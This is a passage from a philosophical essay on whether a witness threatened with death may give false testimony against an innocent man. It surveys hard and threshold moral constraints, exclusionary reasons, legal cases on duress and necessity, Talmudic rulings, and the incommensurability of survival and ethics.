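straightforward maximiser: 30 + 40*rq*.

If half the population is constrained, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximisers average 30 + 8 − 1 = 37 and straightforward maximisers average 30 + 4 = 34. If *q* rises to 0.4, the averages are 36 and 38, so straightforward maximisers do better. With these payoffs and an evenly divided population, constrained maximisers do better only if *p* is more than two and a half times *q*.

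This argument protects only people who can offer something in return. Each witness in the cells can help the other by staying silent. The honourable man in Kant's example can do nothing for the witness, so the witness has no bargain with him to keep.

### When keeping the bargain is fatal

Thomas Hobbes, who also based morality on self-interest, thought that some bargains could not bind. According to *Leviathan* (1651), people escape a state of war by making covenants in which each gives up certain rights if others do the same. But a covenant not to defend oneself against force is always void, because people give up rights only to make themselves safer, so nobody can intelligibly give up the right to resist being killed. A man may agree that others can kill him if he breaks his word, but he cannot agree not to resist them. Hobbes adds that anyone would rather risk death by resisting than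 submit to certain death, which is why armed guards accompany condemned men to their execution.

Hobbes's rule about covenants does not quite cover a witness who testifies against a third person, because the witness is not resisting an attacker. Hobbes addresses this situation in a later chapter, where he argues that someone compelled to break the law by the terror of immediate death is completely excused, because no law can oblige people to abandon their own preservation.

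Gauthier's early view was stricter. He held that if a person acquires a disposition because she has good reason to expect it to make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this with two people on a desert island who can see through each other's bluffs. One always carries out his threats and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the second to refuse, even though he would die.

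Gauthier later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he holds that it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. You should still keep a bad bargain. If you offer $100 for something worth $100 to you, you should pay even if you discover that the owner would have taken $50. The agreement between the two witnesses is also binding, because it gives each a 50% chance instead of 30%, although either could get 70% by betraying the other. But suppose Kant's man once swore never to lie in court. If he keeps his oath, he has one chance in ten of living. If he had never sworn it, he could testify and certainly live. By Gauthier's test, the oath was foolish and he may break it.

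A promise that lapses when it becomes too burdensome may be worth little to the person who receives it. Gauthier shows this with a farmer who wants his neighbour's help now and offers to help her later. The exchange has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, more than the 5 he would get without it. But if it turns out to be worth nothing, he would have done better never to promise, so he won't keep his word. His neighbour can foresee this. She gets 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he doesn't, so his promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her. She turns him down because she gets 9 by working alone. Members of a resistance group have the same problem if they will protect one another only until staying silent would get them killed.

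Gauthier solves this by letting people commit to general policies. Someone whose policy is to keep her word can accept an occasional loss, as long as she does better overall than she would without it. He makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out. No rational policy could include them, because the loss from a failed threat would be greater than everything the policy had gained. This might seem to imply that no rational policy could require anyone to die.

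Parfit's revised version of the island case shows that this does not follow. Suppose that the man who ignores threats would have died years ago if he had not become that kind of person. Even if he dies today, he will have lived longer than he otherwise would have, so by the test he should withhold the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Parfit sees no reason for him to die for a disposition merely because it once saved him. (Parfit was criticising another of Gauthier's essays, which uses essentially the same test.) Gauthier could count only the benefits of having the disposition now, which would save the man on the island. But this would also release people from any promise they could break quickly and in secret, and constrained maximisation was meant to make such promises binding.

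Parfit's general objection is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He imagines a robber who threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that the threats become pointless. Taking the drug is rational, but burning his own manuscripts under its influence, as he then does, is not. Gauthier answers that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, including through the opportunities it opens up. For example, only a person who will return a favour can sincerely promise to do so. Parfit accepts that believing Gauthier's view might benefit the believer, but denies that this makes the view true. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational people must wear pink bow ties, the belief would be beneficial but still false.

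Who is right may hardly matter in practice when keeping a promise requires little sacrifice. But when keeping it would mean death, Gauthier can point only to what the agent gained earlier by being the sort of person who keeps promises. If the reason to refuse is respect for the accused, it does not depend on what the witness gained in the past and is as strong as ever on the day of the trial.

### Constraints without infinite weight

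A defender of hard constraints still has to explain how a reason to refuse can defeat the reason to stay alive. An infinite penalty doesn't explain this, since it made the doctor's three drugs look equally bad. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz offers another mechanism, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when making decisions about the boy's education. Colin wants to leave his job and write a book, but he would have to keep the job to pay for an expensive school. This is a real reason against the school, and the promise doesn't weaken it, but the promise gives Colin a reason not to act on it.

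Suppose the witness has sworn to tell the truth whatever the danger to himself. The danger gives him a reason of strength 90 to testify falsely, and a small bribe gives him another of strength 5. His reason to tell the truth has a strength of only 20. If he simply weighed these reasons, he would testify falsely, by 95 to 20. But the oath excludes the danger from this decision, which leaves 20 against 5, so he tells the truth. None of these reasons has infinite strength. The danger keeps its full strength in other decisions, so he may still flee the night before to escape it.

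Gauthier's promise-keeper restricts her own deliberation in a similar way. According to Gauthier, someone cannot sincerely give her word while still intending to consider breaking it in case that turns out best. She has to leave that option out of her deliberations.

Exclusion also answers a common charge against strict moral rules. Neumann (1982), in *Side Constraint Morality*, observes that moralists who do not maximise anything have appeared irrational when asked about a lie that would save a life, because they exclude particular circumstances from consideration. A witness with an exclusionary reason can notice every circumstance, know exactly what he will lose by refusing and regret it deeply, but he is not permitted to decide on that basis.

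An exclusionary reason, however, excludes only some reasons. The witness's oath applies to danger to himself, so if the ruler also threatens his brothers, he still weighs their lives in the ordinary way. To produce a hard constraint, the exclusion would have to cover every reason for doing the forbidden act, and it would need an explanation of why it is reasonable to disregard so much. In another of Raz's examples, Ann declines to consider a complicated investment late at night because she is too tired to trust her judgement. A terrified witness might likewise distrust his judgement, but a calm witness who fully understands his situation has no such reason to. His reason for disregarding the danger has to be that he could escape it only by using the accused.

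### Why prohibitions rarely conflict

Hard constraints would be unworkable if they often conflicted. Duties to help often do, since a lifeguard cannot swim in two directions at once, but prohibitions rarely do, because a person can refrain from lying, stealing and killing at the same time. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* lecture notes apply this to a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent man. He would face a dilemma if he had strict duties both not to kill and to prevent killing, but on Nozick's view he has only the duty not to kill. He may save the ten in any way that violates nobody's rights, and if there is no such way, he may let the riot happen.

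Kant makes a related point when he writes that everyone can always obey a moral command, whereas even someone who wants to be happy often lacks the physical power to achieve it. The witness may have no means of staying alive, but he can always decline to lie. If the ruler hangs him for refusing, he has still violated no duty. His duties are consistent partly because they do not include preserving his life by any means necessary. If they did, he would do wrong whether he lied or refused. A prohibition on suicide would not create this conflict, because he does not kill himself when the ruler has him executed.

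In most cases, including the original witness case, there is a way to keep every prohibition, even if nobody could survive it. One exception is a driver whose brakes fail, who may be about to hit someone whichever way she steers. The witness who gave the ruler his word was in a similar position. A ban on uncertain violations is also much harder to keep, because almost any act carries a small risk of harming someone.

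### Forbidding one violation that would prevent five

Suppose the ruler convinces the witness that if he refuses to testify, five other people will give false evidence against five other innocent men, who will all hang. A hard constraint still forbids him to testify, so there are five judicial murders instead of one. If such murders are so terrible that nobody may take part in one even to stay alive, it seems irrational to forbid an act that would reduce their number. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985), Scheffler traces the puzzle to a plausible idea about rationality, that if one option is certain to achieve your goal better than another, you should choose that option.

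According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick can reply that the paradox depends on two assumptions he rejects: that killing is wrong because its results are bad, and that the badness of several killings adds up to more than the badness of one. He then needs another explanation of the constraint, and it cannot simply be that people should limit their own wrongdoing. Frances Kamm discusses a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people, and who can now save them only by killing someone else. If he does nothing, he will have murdered five people, yet it still seems wrong for him to kill the sixth.

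Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), looks for the explanation in the agent's aim. After a car crash on a deserted road, you need to get your injured friends to hospital. The only person nearby with a car is a frightened old woman, who will give you the keys only if you twist her grandchild's arm. If you do it, the child's pain becomes your aim, and if a gentle twist isn't enough, you must twist harder. Nagel thinks this is wrong because you are pursuing something evil when you should avoid it because it is evil. Similarly, if the court doubts the false witness's story, he has to make it more damning. If he refuses to lie, he doesn't aim at anybody's death. This explains why the two choices feel so different to the person making them. It may not satisfy the five people who hang if he refuses, since they would presumably prefer him to lie.

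Kamm's own answer, in the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996), starts from the victims. If morality permitted killing one person to prevent five killings, anyone could permissibly be killed for that purpose. Forbidding it gives everyone a higher status, which Kamm calls inviolability. This status depends on what morality permits people to do to one another, not on what they actually do. Even if the five men hang, each keeps this status because nobody was permitted to kill him. A constraint that expresses inviolability is not meant to reduce the number of violations, so it does not defeat its own purpose when it leads to more of them.

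Kagan objected that permitting such killings would make people less inviolable but also more "saveable", since others could do more to rescue them. It is unclear why inviolability should matter more. Another problem is that inviolability may be good to have even if no one has it. Nagel, who adopted a view close to Kamm's in *Personal Rights and Public Space* (1995), acknowledges that the argument seems to infer that people have certain rights from the claim that it would be better if they did. He thinks this inference may be acceptable in ethics, though not in most other subjects. Parfit similarly objects to Gauthier that the benefits of holding a belief do not make it true.

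People who cared only about their own safety might well reject the constraint. Suppose you know that you will be one of the six potential victims, but not which one. Your chance of living is five in six if the witness may testify against one to save five, and one in six if he may not. But the ruler would have no reason to threaten the five if he knew that no witness would ever give in, so even selfish people may want witnesses to be known for refusing. That reputation doesn't help against a murderer who isn't trying to influence anyone, and it doesn't always stop threats, as the example of the man with the coconut shows.

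## Constraints that give way when survival is at stake

A hard constraint forbids the witness to testify falsely even if five other men will hang because he refuses. Many people can accept this constraint, but few would accept it if the ruler threatened to burn down a city with everyone in it. A threshold constraint lets them keep the rule in the first case and break it in the second.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended such a view in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article on whether Israel's security service could justifiably torture people to save lives. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) summarises the view as holding that the forbidden act may become required, as well as permissible, once the threshold is passed, and that averting horrors counts for more than making people well off. A threat to burn the city might therefore release the witness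 from the constraint when a promise to make every citizen rich would not.

Permissions can have thresholds too. Anna may save herself instead of three strangers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as equally plausible that a permission to favour oneself lapses when using it would be disastrous enough, so she might have to die to save a million people.

### Fixed and growing thresholds

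Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina want to make thresholds precise enough for economic analysis. In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), they propose using mathematical threshold functions to determine when an act may infringe a constraint. A simple function of this kind permits the act only if

B − H > T,

where *B* is the harm the act prevents, *H* is the harm it inflicts and *T* is the threshold. If *T* were zero, any net benefit would do.

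Suppose first that *T* is fixed at 100. Testimony that hangs one innocent man inflicts a harm of 100, so, as before, the witness may give it only to prevent a loss of more than 200. The danger to him alone is 90, which is not enough. Now suppose instead that *T* always equals *H*. The loss must then be more than twice the harm. The two versions set the same threshold for a single hanging, but different thresholds whenever the harm is not 100.

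| What the testimony does | Harm inflicted | Loss needed, fixed threshold | Loss needed, growing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs a man a small fine | 1 | more than 101 | more than 2 |
| Hangs one man | 100 | more than 200 | more than 200 |
| Hangs five men | 500 | more than 600 | more than 1,000 |
| Hangs fifty men | 5,000 | more than 5,100 | more than 10,000 |

The fixed threshold is too strict about small wrongs. Under it, the witness would have to accept a nine in ten chance of execution to spare a neighbour a fine. It is also too lax about large wrongs. If everyone under threat faces the same odds as the witness, he may not help to hang one man to protect two, but he may help to hang 50 to protect 57. Under the growing threshold, he may tell the lie that gets his neighbour fined, and he may help to hang 50 people only if at least 112 are in danger.

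Setting the threshold at a constant ratio of lives saved to lives taken also causes problems. In *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency* (2011), Christopher Wonnell imagines someone who would kill ten innocent people only to save ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. That ratio would forbid using an atomic bomb that killed 10 million people but saved the human race of 7 billion, a ratio of only 700 to 1. A more complicated function could fit both judgements. But Wonnell also warns that thresholds invite political abuse, because officials have so much freedom to decide which acts the constraint covers and when it yields.

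The growing threshold also looks very much like a weight. Under a weighted model that counts inflicted harm double, the witness should likewise testify when *B* is more than twice *H*. Amartya Sen argued that a threshold theory must ultimately compare two sets of consequences, one of which is the badness of breaking the rule. Moore agrees that consequences always matter on his view, but denies that they determine what is right. He would say that the lie is wrong for the witness to tell, rather than a bad event that the witness could make up for by stopping other people from lying.

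### One more hostage

Alexander mainly objects that the threshold is arbitrary. If a thousand lives can justify torturing an innocent person, why isn't the threshold nine hundred, or two thousand? Anthony Ellis raises the same problem in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, using a murder that would save one hostage and a murder that would save 400. Alexander suspects that deontologists added thresholds only to escape counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports having a threshold.

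His other objection doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. Suppose it is a thousand lives, and the ruler will kill 999 hostages unless the witness testifies. The witness must refuse, so 999 people die. If one more person had been in the prison, the witness could have testified, the accused would have hanged, and all thousand hostages would have gone free, including the extra one. Anyone who wants to save the hostages therefore has a reason to push a bystander into the prison. If the threshold makes the testimony required as well as permissible, the bystander's arrival turns a forbidden killing into a duty. Pushing him in might itself be wrong, but a volunteer who walked in would have the same effect.

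Moore answers the charge of arbitrariness with the old puzzle about how many stones make a heap. Nobody can give the number, but heaps exist, and two stones are not a heap. Similarly, it can be clear that saving two people doesn't justify torture and that saving a city does, even if nobody can say where the line falls. Many moral limits are like this. *Vague Value* gives the example that you may save a friend at the expense of a few strangers but not of very many, although no precise number seems to mark the limit.

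Saying that the threshold is vague is a good answer to someone who demands an exact number, but a weaker one to the volunteer objection. If the killing is clearly forbidden with 800 hostages and clearly permissible with 1,200, then 400 volunteers can still change the verdict by joining the hostages. Vagueness also doesn't explain why there should be a limit at all, so it doesn't answer the part of Alexander's complaint about adding thresholds merely to escape counterexamples.

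In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a book on Alexander's work, Moore argues that the more stringent obligation prevails on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save people until enough lives are at risk, at which point the duty to save them becomes more stringent. On this view, the threshold is the point where the order changes, so it doesn't have to be added to the theory separately. Moore acknowledges that he needs a way to measure stringency that doesn't assume which duty prevails. Otherwise, calling a duty more stringent only restates that it prevails.

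Another difficulty is how many people the witness may sacrifice once the threshold is passed. If he may sacrifice one person to save 1,200, may he sacrifice two, or 1,199? Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would permit any sacrifice that leaves more people alive. Alexander objects that, past the threshold, people whose deaths would save others become "expendable resources."

Christa Johnson replies in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (2019) that the constraint still applies even when breaking it is permissible. She compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia does so by giving a million dollars to charity, and Janik by killing an innocent bystander to reach a bomb detonator inside the man's body. We would admire Claudia for acting with pride and without hesitation, but we would worry about Janik if he felt the same way. Johnson thinks he should feel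 a kind of remorse, mixed with the knowledge that he had to act, and that this shows continuing respect for the man he killed. Her account explains what Janik owes the dead man afterwards, but we can't tell from the emotion alone how many people must be in danger before he may kill.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) contains the best-known threshold in the ethics of war. Walzer thinks armies may not deliberately kill civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as conquest by the Nazis, and it must threaten the survival of a political community, not just of the leaders who make the decision. He argues that Britain may have been in this position when it began bombing German cities, because it stood almost alone and had few other ways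 to strike back. The emergency was long over by the time the Allies bombed Dresden in 1945, and most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after it had passed.

Walzer doesn't extend this permission to individuals. A man in danger may fight his attackers, but he may not kill innocent people to save himself. So Walzer's view doesn't help the witness. Walzer admits that he isn't sure he can explain why a nation should be different without giving communal life a transcendence he doesn't believe it has. He suggests that the difference may just be the number of people in a nation, but then an equally large crowd of strangers should have the same permission. In a later essay, *Emergency Ethics* (1988), he relies more on the value of a way of life that people inherit and pass on to their children.

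C. A. J. Coady objects that Walzer favours states without good reason. Other groups also believe their communities face destruction, and some would use the same argument to defend terrorism. Igor Primoratz thinks Walzer sets the threshold too low, because loss of political independence might meet it. He would limit the exception to cases in which a people faces extermination or expulsion from its land. Brian Orend rejects the exception and describes supreme emergencies as tragedies in which a state does wrong whatever it chooses. Walzer's position is not far from Orend's, because he thinks leaders in a supreme emergency must kill the innocent and will be guilty of doing so. On his view, the bombing is neither wholly justified nor excused.

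### The nuclear weapons opinion

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could be lawful. It found that such acts would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not "conclude definitively" whether they would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on these findings, and the Court adopted them by the casting vote of its president, Mohammed Bedjaoui.

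The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons left open whether a state may use them when its survival is at stake, though people sometimes read it as allowing an exception. The judges who voted against the paragraph on this question disagreed about the right answer. Some thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance, while Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court should have decided the question. The opinion is compatible with both a hard constraint and a threshold constraint that yields when a state faces destruction.

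Whether a constraint gives way also depends on whose survival counts. Bedjaoui warned in a declaration against placing the survival of a state above that of humanity. A threshold that considers only the threatened state could permit a nuclear strike that endangered everyone else. Zamir and Medina's functions avoid this in principle because they subtract the harm an act inflicts, although someone would have to estimate that harm before the strike.

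### Justification and excuse

Courts have also judged people who killed to survive. A defendant who claims a justification says the act was permissible in the circumstances, while one who offers an excuse admits it was wrong but denies deserving blame for it. Either may lead to an acquittal, and Moore reports that influential Israeli legal theorists saw no need for the law to treat them differently, though he thinks the distinction is basic to morality.

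Whether danger justifies an act or merely excuses it matters most for what other people may do. Suppose a witness who has been threatened into lying in court asks a clerk, whom nobody has threatened, to forge a letter that supports his story. If the danger justifies the false testimony, the clerk may usually help him. If the danger merely excuses it, the clerk has no excuse of his own, and the friends of the accused may try to stop them both.

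An excuse also depends on the person. A witness who lied in terror may have one, while a witness who lied calmly in the same danger may not. A threshold constraint would treat them alike, because both would have lost the same by refusing to lie.

Excusing the witness differs from allowing a trade. A trade changes what he may do, so he can take it into account when he decides, whereas an excuse changes only how others should judge him afterwards. Expecting people to forgive him for lying gives him no reason to think that lying is permissible.

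### The plank and the lifeboat

Kant draws the same distinction, or a similar one, in the case of a shipwrecked man who pushes another man off a plank to save himself. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that no criminal penalty could deter the man, because he will certainly drown if he leaves the other on the plank, while a court might never convict him. Even with a nine in ten chance of being hanged later, he would be more likely to live if he pushed. Kant concludes that the courts cannot punish the act, but insists that it is still wrong and that necessity cannot make it lawful.

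Kant therefore exempts the man from punishment but does not justify or fully excuse his act. His rule about what the man may do is a hard constraint. Kant weighs drowning against hanging only to predict what the man will do, whatever the law threatens. Moore thinks people in such a situation might have an excuse, but he too denies that they have a justification.

In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), English judges ruled on the case of sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. The boy was already ill, and the defendants argued that they would all have died if they had not killed him. Lord Coleridge asked, "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" He added that judges must often set standards they could not reach themselves. The court accepted neither a justification nor an excuse, so its rule was a hard constraint. The Crown then commuted the death sentences, which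 recognised how desperate the men had been without permitting later crews to do the same.

An American court had been more permissive in *United States v. Holmes* (1842), after sailors threw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Moore notes that the court would have considered the killings justified if a fair procedure had selected the victims. None of the four models captures this very well. Drawing lots does not save more lives or increase the danger, but in the court's view it changes whether the killing is permissible. The closest model is a hard constraint with an exception for fair selection.

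### Duress in English law

In *Howe* (1987), two of the defendants had taken part in killing two young men. They said they had obeyed a violent man named Murray because they feared for their lives. The House of Lords, then the highest English court, held that duress is no defence to murder, for either the killer or an accomplice. Lord Hailsham thought the law could expect an ordinary person to be capable of heroism when the alternative was taking an innocent life. The court therefore treated the prohibition on murder as a hard constraint, which duress could neither justify nor excuse breaking.

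English courts accept duress as a defence to most other crimes. In *Hudson and Taylor* (1971), two young women gave false evidence at a trial because a gang had threatened to cut them up, and they saw one of its members watching from the public gallery. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions for perjury. Their case is the closest in English law to that of Kant's witness, although their lie protected a guilty man and did not lead to anyone's execution. Lawyers usually classify duress as an excuse, so the decision doesn't imply that the women were right to lie.

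Together, the two cases resemble lexical priority, with the ban on murder first, the defendant's life second and most other laws third. But this ranks what courts will excuse, and it has awkward results. After *Howe*, a man who was threatened into stabbing someone, and who meant to cause serious injury, had a possible defence if the victim lived but none if the victim died.

### Erdemović and the firing squad

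In July 1995, near Srebrenica, Dražen Erdemović's unit in the Bosnian Serb army was ordered to shoot busloads of Muslim prisoners. When he objected, he was told he could hand over his gun and join the prisoners. About 1,200 men died at the site that day, and he estimated he had killed around 70.

In 1997 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. Duress can only reduce the sentence, and the defendant, Erdemović, eventually received five years. On the majority's view, he had no justification and at most a partial excuse. The rule is again a hard constraint, because no threat to the soldier can make the killing permissible.

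Antonio Cassese dissented. He thought criminal law should not require martyrdom, and he would have allowed the defence if the threat was immediate and serious, there was no other way to escape it, the soldier had not brought it on himself, and the crime was not out of proportion to the threat. He accepted that killing innocent people would hardly ever meet the last condition. But it might if others would certainly have killed the same victims anyway, since a soldier who refused would die without saving anyone.

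His proposal functions as an excuse, but its proportionality condition resembles a threshold constraint. If Erdemović's shooting added no deaths, even a threshold of twice the added harm would be zero, and the loss of one life would exceed it. But every other member of the firing squad could also truthfully say that the prisoners would have died without his participation, leaving nobody except the officers to blame for the deaths of 1,200 men.

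### The Talmudic ranking

The Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 74a) explicitly ranks survival against the commandments. If someone threatens to kill a Jew unless he breaks a commandment, he is justified in breaking it to stay alive, and usually required to. But he must accept death rather than commit idolatry, murder, or forbidden sexual acts such as incest and adultery. Survival therefore has lexical priority over nearly everything except these three prohibitions, which rank above it. The ranking changes during religious persecution, when he must die rather than break even a minor custom, because the survival of the community's faith is at stake as well as his own life.

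Whether someone may testify falsely to save their own life can depend on what the testimony would do. Elsewhere in the Talmud (Ketubot 19a), the sage Rava considers witnesses who must sign a false document about money or die. He would advise them to sign, because only the three exceptions outweigh a life. Testimony intended to get an innocent man executed is much closer to murder, which is one of those exceptions.

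For murder, the Talmud gives a reason instead of citing a verse. A man says the lord of his town has ordered him to kill someone or be killed. He is told that he must let himself be killed, because nobody can say his blood is redder than the other man's. This sounds like a comparison of two equal lives, but equality alone would leave him free to do either, so the argument also needs a rule that nobody may kill without a better claim to live.

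The Tosefta, an early rabbinic collection, does not always let a group sacrifice one member to save the rest, as it would if only the number of lives mattered. If attackers tell travellers to hand over one of their number or all be killed, the travellers must all die rather than hand anyone over, unless the attackers have named the person they want. Later rabbis disagreed about whether a named man also had to deserve death before the others could give him up.

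The rule against killing protects people who threaten nobody. *Torture and the Ticking Bomb* opens with a passage from Maimonides, which says that everyone must rescue a person from a pursuer, even by cutting off the pursuer's hand or blinding him. The rule also doesn't require people to give away what keeps them alive. In a Talmudic case, two travellers in the desert have only enough water for one, and Rabbi Akiva holds that the owner may drink it. George Fletcher, whom Moore cites, thinks the ruling depends on the difference between killing and letting die. Self-love may explain why the owner keeps his water, but it could hardly justify taking water that belonged to the other traveller.

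Maimonides also considers someone who breaks one of the three prohibitions under threat when he should have let himself be killed. In Maimonides' view the man has sinned, but no court may punish him, even if he killed. The House of Lords agrees that he should have died rather than kill, but it would convict him of murder.

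## The view that survival and ethics share no common scale

In *Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge doubted that anyone could measure the value of one life against another. Some philosophers similarly doubt that a life can be measured against a wrong. Some of them think the two values have no common measure, so nobody could say how many points of survival would make up for one false statement in court. Others think there is no neutral standpoint from which to weigh them. On this view, a person has a prudential reason, based on their own interests, to give the false testimony and a moral reason to refuse, and nothing further decides between the two.

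A person could hold either view without the other. Suppose the witness can convert wrongs into points of survival, but the rate is 0 by the standards of prudence and 2 by the standards of morality. He has a common scale but may have no way to decide which rate to use. Or he may judge from a single standpoint from which both his own life and the accused's matter, and still be unable to rank his options.

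### A small improvement

Joseph Raz imagines someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, any improvement to the legal career would make it the better one. But a small rise in the lawyer's salary doesn't seem to settle the choice, so the careers are not equally good either. Raz treats this as the mark of incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the same reasoning about preferences back to the 1950s, and Ruth Chang named it the small-improvement argument.

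Suppose the witness has one chance in ten of living if he refuses to testify. He thinks about it all night and finds neither option better. In the morning the jailer offers him a warm coat if he testifies. Testifying with the coat is better than testifying without it, but he still doesn't find it better than refusing, so the two options were not equal to begin with. For a witness with *w* = 1.5, both options score exactly 10, so the coat would make testifying the better one.

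The obvious reply is that one option is better and the witness can't tell which. A man who is unsure would also be unmoved by a coat, since he would expect the true difference to be much bigger. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that he isn't just ignorant. Chang tries to provide one by elimination, and in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* denies that in such cases one of the ordinary relations holds without our knowing which.

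Regret is weaker evidence for this view than it may seem. Whatever the witness does, he will lose something that nothing he gains can replace. James Griffin points out that this also happens when the options are easy to rank. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate may still miss the chocolate. The witness could likewise be certain that he should refuse and still mourn the years he gives up.

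### Goods that people refuse to price

Raz also argues that some goods depend on people refusing to compare them with others. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that believing companionship and money cannot be compared is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. In his view, a person without this belief may live well in other ways but cannot have that kind of relationship. He does not explain the indignation by saying that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason.

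Honesty might work like this too. Perhaps a man who would testify falsely for a large enough reward was never honest. This would explain why the witness shouldn't look for an exchange rate, but it wouldn't show that he must refuse. On Raz's account, he could give up being honest without acting against reason. Chang objects that incommensurability then seems to depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

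Elizabeth Anderson goes further and argues that we misunderstand some goods if we treat them as exchangeable. Her example is a woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks the woman should ask what she owes each of them, not which of them has more value overall. On Anderson's view, a comparison of overall value that serves no practical purpose is neither true nor false. By the same reasoning, a witness who asks how many points of survival the accused is worth has misunderstood his relation to the accused.

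Chang replies that people sometimes do need such comparisons, and the witness seems to be an example, since he must choose by morning. Anderson can answer that the witness can choose instead by asking what he owes the accused. That works well enough if he owes the accused the truth however great the danger. But if enough danger could release him from the obligation, he has to judge how much is enough, which again means comparing his survival with his obligation.

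### Parity

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, suggests that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal when they worked in such different arts.

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so the next sculptor up is also comparable with Mozart, and so on up to Michelangelo.

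One can build a similar series for the witness. Suppose the ruler wants to imprison the accused instead of hanging him. If the false testimony would put the accused in a cell for one night, lying is clearly better than accepting a nine in ten chance of execution. Suppose the sentence then grows one day at a time. If one more day never makes the options incomparable, lying is still comparable with refusing when the sentence reaches forty years, even if neither option is better by then and the two are not equal.

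Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", much as the puzzle about the heap of stones relies on the vagueness of "heap". Chang denies that the phrase is vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails.

Even if Chang is right, parity does not supply an exchange rate, though it makes it easier to see how the witness could choose reasonably. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. This is similar to an agent-centred option but not quite the same, because a witness might rationally prefer his own life and still have no moral permission to save it by lying.

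### Preferences with gaps

Standard expected utility theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Decision theorists can represent an agent who can't rank their options by dropping this assumption and replacing the single utility function with a set of them. The agent then prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher score. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that preferences can be represented this way if they satisfy the theory's other main assumptions, including continuity.

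Suppose the witness has no single weight *w* but a range from 1.2 to 1.6. False testimony scores 100 − 60*w*, which is 28 at the lowest weight and 4 at the highest. Refusing scores his percentage chance of living. His preferences are therefore:

| Chance of living if he refuses | Which option is better |
|---|---|
| More than 28% | Refusing, on every weight |
| Between 4% and 28% | Neither, because the weights disagree |
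| Less than 4% | Testifying, on every weight |

He has no preference when his chance is 10%, and he still has none when it rises to 12%, although he certainly prefers the higher chance. His case is a numerical example of the small-improvement argument.

The claim that there is no common scale can be weaker or stronger, depending on how wide the range of weights is. A witness whose weights run from 1.2 to 1.6 has an approximate exchange rate between survival and ethics. If nothing can be said about the rate, the weights must run from zero upwards without limit. He can then prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good on both counts. He would prefer fleeing to refusing, since neither wrongs anybody and fleeing is safer, but he could not rank testifying above or below refusing unless refusing were perfectly safe.

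The witness still has to choose. Under what the economist Amartya Sen calls optimisation, a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. By that standard, he would have no justified choice if he had a 10% chance of living. Under what Sen calls maximisation, it is enough that no alternative is better, so he may do either. Chang, in between, thinks that a justified choice needs some positive relation between the options, but that parity is enough.

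Gaps cause a further difficulty when chance is involved. Suppose the witness can't decide and agrees to toss a coin. Under one plan he testifies on heads, refuses on tails, and gets the coat either way. Under the other he refuses on heads, testifies on tails, and gets no coat. It seems obvious that he should choose the plan with the coat. That plan is better on every weight in his range, since the two are otherwise equally likely to lead to each act. Yet however the coin lands, he can't say that the plan with the coat turned out better, because he can't rank testifying against refusing, even when one comes with the coat. Caspar Hare introduced a puzzle of this kind in 2010 and thinks one should take the small benefit, but philosophers still disagree.

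### Trivial lies and massacres

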